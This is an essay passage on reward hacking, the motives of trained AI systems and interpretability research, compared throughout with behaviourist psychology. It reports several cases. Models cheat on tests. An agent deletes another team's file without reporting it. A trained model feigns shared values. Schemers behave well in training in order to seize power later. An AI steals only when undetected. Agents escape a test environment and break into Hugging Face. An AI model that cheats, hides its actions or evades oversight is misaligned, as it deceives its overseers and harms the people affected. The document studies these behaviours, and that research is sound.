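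The broadest recent comparison is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the safety-testing company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. Its reward-hacking test measures how often 20 models cheat to complete ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. The table gives some of the results, including three that Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports for models from Anthropic, xAI and Google.

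| Model | Developer | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they don't end up in training data. It does paid work for AI laboratories, but says that it funds the public tests itself and has sole editorial control over them (Gray Swan, 2026). The wide range among models suggests that capable models don't inevitably learn to cheat. We can't tell from these results why some cheat less. Their training may have contained fewer loopholes or penalised cheating more often, or they may be better at recognising a test.

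Individual cases can be ambiguous too. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an example in which an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was using, and didn't report it. The agent may have wanted to look successful, or it may have failed to check whether anyone needed the file.

We learn more about models by changing their instructions than by counting how often they cheat. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, ran 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks with three prompts and checked all 1,518 attempts individually. Without a warning, the models cheated in 33.0% of attempts. The rate fell to 8.5% with the strictest prompt, which included a list of forbidden methods and a warning that cheating would mean automatic failure. Some of the remaining cheating shifted from searching the web for answers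 to probing the computers that ran the test.

According to this warning, a model that cheated would fail the task, so a model that pursues only its score would cheat less, as would one that tries to follow instructions. A better test would forbid cheating but make clear that a model that cheated would still pass. The shift in methods looks like the persistence that Hull called striving, though a model may also have interpreted a ban on one method as permission to use another. *Quickly assessing reward hacking like behavior in LLMs* likewise found that small changes in wording made a large difference, so we should be cautious about attributing a fixed motive to a model.

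A model that learns to cheat in training can also start to misbehave in other ways. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) gave a model information about reward hacking and then trained it on real programming tasks that Anthropic uses. As they expected, it learned to cheat, but it also began to cooperate with malicious users, reason about harmful goals, and pretend to share its developers' values. *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* found that training on fairly harmless cheating led to cheating in situations where it would do serious harm. The training must therefore have changed more than the cheating responses themselves. It could have produced a desire for reward, a general readiness to break rules, or a tendency to play the part of an untrustworthy assistant.

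### Several motives, one training record

In December 2025 Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research proposed the *behavioural selection model*, a general way to think about such possibilities. They treat a trained system as a collection of cognitive patterns, meaning processes that influence what it does. Some patterns lead to actions during training that cause the training to preserve or strengthen them, and we should expect these patterns to have the most influence once developers deploy the system.

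Three kinds of motive do equally well by this standard. A *fitness-seeker* wants reward, or something closely connected to its own selection. A *schemer* wants something else in the long run, and behaves well in training so that it will have the power to get it later. A *kludge* is a collection of narrower motives that together happen to earn a high reward. Suppose developers train a model to write programs and reward it when the programs pass their tests:

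| Motive | Behaviour in training | Likely behaviour in new circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| Fitness-seeker | Passes the tests, and cheats when that works better | Looks for whatever now determines its score |
| Schemer | The same | Tries to gain power when it thinks it can succeed |
| Kludge | The same | Repeats its old tricks, even where they gain nothing |

If all three do the same things in training, they receive the same rewards. Redwood Research suggests that which of them emerges depends on other features of the learning process, such as whether it favours simple motives. A single aim that applies to every task might be easier to learn than many separate ones. A schemer has to work out each time that good behaviour serves its long-term plan, and because this extra step never changes what it does in training, the step might disappear. So far, these are only plausible guesses.

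Machines of the same kind can also differ in what they pursue. One fitness-seeker might care about the reward for a whole task, and another only about the return on its current action. If the only reward comes at the end and the discount factor γ is 1, every action's return equals the reward for the task, so training can't distinguish between them. Redwood Research thinks the second would be less dangerous, because seizing power would take many coordinated actions.

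In this model, "motive" describes how a system turns situations into actions, including situations it hasn't met before, and a motive need not be a thought. According to Redwood Research, a system seeks return if it behaves as though it wants return, and it could do so without working out each time how to get it. This view is close to the interpretive answer, and it leaves open what happens inside the network.

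In 2026, Mallen clarified that the model leaves out how a system might change its own motives by reflecting on them. It also leaves out how ideas might spread among AI systems after training. He thinks reflection might be the main influence on what AI systems want, and points out that culture has shaped many human motives that natural selection alone wouldn't explain.

Like Skinner's selection by consequences, the behavioural selection model explains apparent purpose by the consequences of past actions. Skinner used this history to explain behaviour without inner causes, but Mallen and Shlegeris use it to infer which inner causes are likely, and they find that several are consistent with the same history.

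A defender of Skinner could rightly object that a machine's history determines its behaviour, since we can calculate the final weights exactly from the starting weights, the learning rule and everything that happened in training. But a history in this sense includes the machine's internal state at every step, while Skinner's histories contained only situations, responses and consequences. Two networks with the same history in Skinner's sense can behave differently when somebody moves the coin.

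### When the reward depends only on behaviour

In CoinRun, pursuing the wrong goal earned as much reward as pursuing the right one. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argued in 2025 that in more important cases, pursuing the wrong goal will earn more. He calls a reward function "behaviourist" if it depends only on a system's visible actions and what happens in the world, not on what the system is thinking. Nearly all the reward functions engineers now use are behaviourist.

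Suppose an AI has 100 chances to steal, and its supervisors would notice 95 of the thefts. It gains 1 point for each unnoticed theft and loses 10 for each noticed one.

| What the AI does | Total reward |
|---|---|
| Never steals | 0 |
| Always steals | 5 − 950 = −945 |
| Steals only when nobody will notice | 5 |

The designers meant to penalise all stealing, but they penalise it only when the AI is caught, so an AI earns the most reward if it steals when it can avoid detection. Byrnes concludes that a sufficiently capable system will come to want to break rules whenever it can get away with it.

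He thinks traps wouldn't solve the problem. A prisoner who is caught every time he tries to escape learns to recognise when guards are watching. If he later finds the guards gone and the gate open, he'll still leave. Likewise, an AI that falls for a staged opportunity to steal may learn only to look more carefully for signs of staging.

Byrnes is mainly concerned with future systems that plan in a brainlike way, and with language models only if most of their ability comes to depend on reinforcement learning. Critics have replied that supervision only has to be good enough that the AI can't exploit its weaknesses systematically, and that AI assistants could help to provide it. In the example above, if the AI can't tell which five thefts will go unnoticed, it does best by never stealing. Another reply is that developers give rewards for what happens over limited periods, so a secret plan that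 would take years to succeed wouldn't earn any. Byrnes answers that people's plans aren't limited in this way, and gives the example of his ten-year-old son, who is already working towards a career that he has planned for the next thirty years.

It isn't clear that a reward that depends on the AI's thoughts would be safer. It would also make mistakes, and an AI might learn to produce the thoughts that get rewarded. Byrnes partly accepts this, and notes that a reward for curiosity isn't behaviourist but would make the problem worse. His argument is best read as identifying a pressure that grows as an AI gets better at telling when it can escape detection. How an AI responds to that pressure also depends on the motives it starts with, as Turner's argument suggests.

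### The Hugging Face agents and a chimpanzee named Nim

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test got out of their controlled environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to the Ukrainian news site InternetUA (2026), they were trying to find the answers to the test. But METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined the agents' behaviour, reasoning and communication, and concluded in August that they seemed to have attacked mainly to understand how the test's scoring worked, and less to steal the answers.

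Either motive would explain a break-in, so METR needed other evidence to choose between them. What agents write while they work is useful evidence, especially if it matches what they do next, but it isn't a direct record of what caused their actions. In one experiment, researchers gave models hints that often changed their answers, and the models frequently didn't mention the hints in their written reasoning. Messages between agents have a further weakness, because an agent that reads another's explanation may repeat it.

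Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues had warned a year earlier, in *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), about inferring motives from striking episodes. They work at the institute that later caught all five models cheating, and they take seriously the possibility that AI systems might secretly pursue their own goals. But they worry that research on this is repeating the mistakes of an earlier attempt to teach apes language.

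In the 1960s Allen and Beatrix Gardner raised a chimpanzee, Washoe, who learned 132 signs. When she first saw a swan, she signed "water bird", which many people took as evidence that she could combine words to express a new idea. Herbert Terrace hoped for similar results from his own chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky. But he recorded every interaction, and the videos showed that Nim's trainers had been prompting him without realising it. In his longest "sentence", which was 16 signs long, Nim repeatedly asked for an orange. Terrace suggested that Nim had learned to keep signing until he got what he wanted. This explains Nim's signing by reinforcement, and Summerfield and colleagues compare his behaviour to reward hacking.

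Summerfield and colleagues find similar problems in research on AI. In the well-known story that GPT-4 hired a worker online and lied to him about being blind, the researcher suggested the website and did the browsing. In a study of cheating at chess, the definition of a hack included unexpected moves, which might just have been bad ones. In other experiments, researchers tell a model to pursue a goal at all costs and then report it as alarming when the model does so. For experiments about shutting a model down, Summerfield and colleagues suggest testing whether the model wavers in the same way between two recommended desserts. If it does, the shutdown experiment may show only that the model handles conflicting instructions badly.

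This criticism applies less to some of the newer work. Kouremetis compared prompts and counted every attempt, and Marks and colleagues tested behaviour that they had never reinforced. It applies more to the Hugging Face attack, which was a single uncontrolled event, however many agents took part. In *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"*, Moody (2026) objects to calling such incidents "rogue" because the word treats software as a person. But the lack of a controlled comparison doesn't show that the agents had no goal, and a reinforcement explanation needs evidence too, such as Terrace's evidence of what Nim's trainers had been doing.

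Researchers could test METR's interpretation in a closed simulation by separating the two things the agents might have been pursuing, as Langosco and colleagues separated the coin from the wall. They could put the answers on one computer and the scoring program on another, and see which the agents broke into first. If the agents broke into the scoring program first, the researchers could repeat the test after giving them a full description of the program. Agents that were only trying to understand the scoring would then have no reason to break in.

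## Do trained networks contain goals and plans?

Skinner argued that nobody could observe an inner state such as thirst, or change it except by changing the animal's surroundings. But researchers can record every number inside a neural network while it chooses an action, alter some of those numbers and run the same choice again. This lets them test whether something inside the network represents a future outcome and guides its behaviour, which they couldn't determine from its rewards and actions alone.

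### Reading a plan and rewriting it

A network's *activations* are the numbers it computes from its present input. They change from moment to moment, whereas its weights stay fixed once training ends. *Probing* tests whether the activations contain a particular piece of information. Researchers record them in many situations and train a second, much simpler program, the probe, to predict that information from them. A linear probe gives each possible answer a score and picks the highest:

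score(k) = w_k · g

Here g is the list of activations, and w_k is the list of weights the probe has learned for answer k. The dot means we multiply the two lists item by item and add the results. Suppose g is (2, −1), the weights for "left" are (1, 0) and those for "right" are (0, 1). "Left" scores 2 and "right" scores −1, so the probe predicts that the agent will go left.

A successful probe shows that the network contains the information, but the network may not use it, in which case changing the information would not change what the network does. A powerful probe may also compute the answer itself instead of reading it from the network, so researchers compare it with a probe that receives only the network's input.

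In an *intervention*, researchers change the activations and watch what the network does, to test whether it uses the information. In the example, adding (0, 4) to g gives (2, 3), which the probe classifies as "right". If the agent then goes right, with its surroundings, weights and training unchanged, the information evidently helps produce the action. Packard and McGaugh followed the same logic when they injected rats' brains, but they could only silence a whole region. Researchers also try random changes of the same size, because any large disturbance might alter behaviour.

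### A network that plans its pushes

In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto marked targets, and one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. In 2019 Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced a network that played well without a built-in planner or model of the game. Networks of this kind also play better when given extra time to compute. This behaviour suggests planning, though a large stock of learned rules of thumb might also produce it.

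In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked inside such a network. They trained it for 250 million steps on 8-by-8 boards with four boxes. By their definition, a system plans if it forms sequences of possible future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts.

The researchers guessed that the network would store its plan square by square. For each square, one probe predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, and another predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Either probe could also predict "never". These probes did far better than probes given only the board. Together, their predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets,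 and the network sometimes replaced a route that wouldn't work. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps before acting, the plans became more accurate.

Rajcic and Søgaard object that researchers who probe for goals have to specify them in advance. This applies to Bush and colleagues, who would have missed a plan stored in some other form, but they could still test whether their guess was right. They built levels with a short route and a long route, in which the agent normally took the short one. They then edited the activations so that the probe would read "never" along the short route, and added a single direction at the start of the long route. The table shows how often the agent then solved the level by the long route.

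| Layer edited | Agent's own path, edit from probe | Agent's own path, random edit | Path of a box, edit from probe | Path of a box, random edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The edit specified only the start of the long route, so the network had to fill in the rest, and the probes showed that its plan had changed to match the edit. Random edits worked much less often on average, though their results varied widely. The timing is also consistent with planning, because during training the network began to benefit from extra computing time at about the stage when the probes could read its plans reliably.

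The evidence that the network *evaluates* its plans is weaker, because it consists of examples chosen by the researchers. The network's design may have helped it learn to plan, since its layers keep the shape of the board and it runs three rounds of computation before each move. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in a network with a different design and in a small version of Pac-Man, but they leave open whether a generic network would learn to plan in a generic environment.

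The network's behaviour seems to meet the first condition for being goal-directed in the strict sense, because the network represents where its pushes will take the boxes and acts accordingly. The second condition is untested. Getting boxes onto targets was always worth the same, so nobody has shown that the network would abandon a plan if its outcome lost its value.

### When look-ahead doesn't determine the move

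The chess program Leela Chess Zero normally searches through possible future moves, but its policy network can choose a move without searching. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner, Kapur and colleagues tested whether this network looks ahead by itself. They kept about 22,500 of 900,000 puzzles, selecting those that the network solved and a weaker one did not, because rules of thumb were less likely to be enough to solve them. In one puzzle, White sacrifices a knight, a pawn takes it, and White's rook gives checkmate.

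The researchers ran the network on each puzzle and again on a slightly altered board that changed its preferred move. They then copied the activations for one square from the second run into the first. Doing this at one of the later layers for the square where the *third* move would land typically lowered the probability of the correct first move from, say, 50% to 13%. Apart from the altered square and the one where the first move lands, even the most influential of the other squares would have lowered it only to about 37%.

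Jenner and colleagues also found a connection that carries information back from the third move's square to the first's. The strength of this connection is one of about 1.5 million similar numbers, yet in more than a tenth of the puzzles, setting it to zero was enough to lower a probability of 50% to 18% or less. A simple probe could predict the third move with 92% accuracy. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) found that the same network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and that it considers more than one line of play. How far it looks ahead depends heavily on the position.

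The chess network shows that a network can learn to look ahead internally, but not that reward alone would have taught it to. As Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) explain in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, engineers train it to match how often a search program visited each possible move. Because that training target comes from a planner, the Sokoban network is better evidence of what reward alone can teach.

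Sandmann and colleagues also found that look-ahead doesn't always determine the move. They worked out which move the network would have chosen if its later layers had added nothing. In 8,648 puzzles, it would have chosen the correct move partway through but ended up choosing another. Jenner's tests gave much the same results on these puzzles as on the solved ones, so the look-ahead seemed to be working. But 87% of the puzzles involved a sacrifice, and the later layers increasingly favoured safe play. When the researchers pushed the activations away from safety, the network chose the correct move in 71.7% of these puzzles.

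Packard and McGaugh found something similar in rats that made a habitual turn although they still knew where the food was. Even if researchers find a plan inside a network and show that it has some influence, they can't yet predict what the network will do.

### A map that can be read but not easily edited

Language models may plan too. In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues reported that a model chose a rhyme before writing the words leading up to it. Arghal and colleagues cite this work among several studies in which models selected later words before producing the ones in between. Their study compares a model's behaviour with its internal picture of a maze.

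In one study, researchers gave the model GPT-OSS-20B a text drawing of a grid, 7 to 15 squares wide, and asked it to move to a goal one step at a time. A probe with an extra layer of processing identified about 70% of the squares correctly from the model's activations. On average it placed the agent and the goal within two squares of their true positions, but it was poor at locating walls. A linear probe did much worse.

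When the model makes a wrong turn, it might not be pursuing the goal, or it might be pursuing it with a mistaken picture of the maze. The decoded map helps to separate these explanations. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid would have been right on the decoded one. This favours the second explanation, though not strongly, because there are only four possible moves and often more than one is right, so a move that is wrong on one map has a fair chance of being right on a slightly different one.

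Arghal and colleagues also found behaviour that a bad map wouldn't explain. When they put a key in a maze with no door, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs. When two routes were equally short and a useless key lay on one of them, the model picked up the key 67% of the time. They suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. A network in the experiments on goal misgeneralisation also collected unnecessary keys, but the language model had been told its goal.

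The interventions were much less successful than in Sokoban. The researchers replaced activations with those from a grid where the agent or the goal had moved, so that a different step was correct. In 456 attempts at a single layer, the model's move never changed. It always changed when they replaced the activations at every layer. But replacing everything the model has computed about the grid is close to showing it a different grid, so this doesn't establish that the map found by the probe guides the moves. The model might store the same information in many places, or it might choose its moves using something other than the map.

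### Does an agent with many goals need a model of the world?

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent that is good at enough different tasks must contain a model of the world. The roboticist Rodney Brooks had argued in 1991, in terms Skinner would have liked, that the world is its own best model and that intelligent behaviour could emerge without internal representations. The proof rules this out for such agents.

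Their theorem concerns environments with a finite number of states, where the agent can see the current state, can get from any state to any other, and always has at least two actions available. The probabilities of what each action leads to don't change over time. Someone gives the agent a goal, such as "go to the kitchen, then press the switch, or else find an engineer". The agent need not be perfect. If the best possible agent would achieve a goal with probability q, this one must achieve it with probability at least (1 − δ)q, for every goal with up to n steps. The theorem says that we can then estimate, from the agent's choices alone, the probability P that any action in any state leads to any other state. The error is at most:

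√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

If P is 0.5 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most about 0.11 for goals with up to 51 steps and 0.03 for goals with up to 501 steps. So an agent that can handle longer goals must have learned more about how its world works.

In the proof, we offer the agent a series of bets. Suppose that pulling a lever opens a door 70% of the time, and we want to learn this probability by watching the agent. We let it choose between two goals, each involving ten pulls of the lever. The first is to step left and then have the door open at most k times. The second is to step right and then have the door open more than k times.

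| k | Chance that the door opens at most k times | Chance that it opens more than k times | Best first step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% | Right |
| 6 | 35% | 65% | Right |
| 7 | 62% | 38% | Left |
| 8 | 85% | 15% | Left |

The agent's first step changes from right to left when k reaches 7, so we can infer that the door opens with a probability between about 0.65 and 0.74. With 100 pulls, the range would be only about one percentage point wide. If the agent sometimes makes mistakes, we learn less, because it may choose the worse goal when the two chances are close.

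Richens and colleagues tried a version of this on trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's assumptions, but the method still recovered the environment fairly accurately. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the proof to agents that choose partly at random and to agents that can't fully observe their environment. The version for random choices requires δ to be below one half.

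The theorem doesn't cover short-sighted agents. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent can be perfect at goals that concern only the next moment without its choices revealing anything about the probabilities. If stepping left is more likely to reach the kitchen than stepping right, the agent just has to step left, whether the chances are 90% and 10% or 51% and 49%. The theorem also doesn't apply to an agent with a single narrow task, such as the CoinRun network or a rat that has only ever pressed one lever. Such an agent may have a model of its world, but its success doesn't prove that it has one. The Sokoban network also has only one task, so Bush and colleagues' evidence doesn't depend on the theorem.

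The theorem also leaves open whether the agent uses its model. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that they show the policy contains enough information to reconstruct the environment, not that the agent plans with it. Block's table of stored responses would pass the same test if it covered enough goals. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that the term "world model" is now ambiguous, and that even a policy can be seen as implicitly containing one. Watson could have accepted a model in this sense, because the researchers recover it by watching what the agent does. To find out whether the agent uses anything like a model when it acts, we have to examine its internal workings.

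### What networks fail to learn in passing

If an agent needs a model of its world to reach many goals, we might expect an agent with enough experience of that world to be ready for new ones. Tolman's rats learned the layout of a maze before there was any food in it, and used what they had learned once food was added. In *Latent learning*, Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025) argue that neural networks usually lack this ability. The networks learn what their current task requires, and often can't apply the same experience to a different task later.

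The simplest example is a model that learns "Plato taught Aristotle". It can then answer "Who did Plato teach?" but often not "Who taught Aristotle?". If the original sentence is in its prompt, it can answer both. So the model has learned the fact and can reverse facts of this kind, but often fails to do so from memory.

Lampinen and colleagues tested this by training small networks from scratch. In one experiment, each network learned many codebooks, each listing a code symbol for each of 40 ordinary symbols. It also practised encoding messages, but for some codebooks the practice messages never used certain symbols. The network could recite these codebooks in full, and could encode the unpractised symbols when the codebook was in its input. Without the codebook, its accuracy on those symbols was close to zero. In a second experiment, networks trained on 20,000 facts and 19,800 of their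 reversals got almost none of the remaining 200 reversals right.

A third experiment was closer to Tolman's. Agents learned to find 15 objects in each maze, and often passed five others that were never their goal. When the researchers later asked them to find one of those five, the agents did much worse than on familiar goals. The researchers had also trained the agents to reproduce what they saw, including the objects they passed, so the poor results weren't because training had encouraged them to ignore everything but their goals.

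The networks did better when facts had strong associations. If every other bird in the training text has wings, a network can predict that eagles do too. Giving the network a record of a relevant earlier experience also helped. This nearly solved the codebook and reversal problems, but only if training had included examples where the network had to use information from earlier in the same text. It helped less in the mazes. The researchers selected the relevant record themselves, whereas a rat would have to find it in its own memory. Results from small networks also may not hold for today's largest language models.

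A network can learn a great deal without reward by predicting text, as language models' grammar shows, but these experiments suggest that its knowledge remains tied to how it was learned. Lampinen and colleagues suspect that animals use their knowledge more flexibly, partly by recalling particular experiences. They cite evidence that damage to the hippocampus sometimes impairs latent learning.

### A planner that reinforcement built

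The Sokoban network seems to separate behaviourism's account of learning from its account of action. "Model-free" describes only how the network learned. Training adjusted its weights according to reward, without giving it a planner, yet the trained network works out where its pushes will lead. This supports an important part of the behaviourist account of learning, because the network is a counterexample to the argument that an animal's behaviour is too far-sighted to have come from reinforcement.

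The network shows that reinforcement can produce a planner, but not that animals' planning arises in this way. People designed its layers to match the board, and it practised for far longer than any laboratory rat. Lampinen's maze results also suggest that rats pick up useful knowledge that networks trained on particular goals tend not to learn.

The network is a more serious problem for Skinner's argument about action, which is that we can skip the inner state and predict behaviour from history. Bush and colleagues changed the inner state directly and kept the network's history and the board the same. From the history and the board alone, we would predict that the agent takes the short route, but it usually took the long one, as someone who could read the edited plan would have predicted.

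To predict what the edit will do, we have to describe it as removing one route from the plan and starting another. Described without the plan, it is only a list of numbers added at certain positions. This holds even if a defender of Skinner counts the edit as another outside cause in the network's history, like feeding salt to a rat. So although reinforcement produced the plan, the explanation has to include it, and Skinner thought explanations did not need such inner states.

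This refutes the general claim that inner states add nothing to explanations of behaviour, but it doesn't show that every trained network plans. The CoinRun network may have just learned to move right. Reward training can produce networks with or without the ability to plan, and the chess network sometimes chooses a different move from the one its look-ahead supports.
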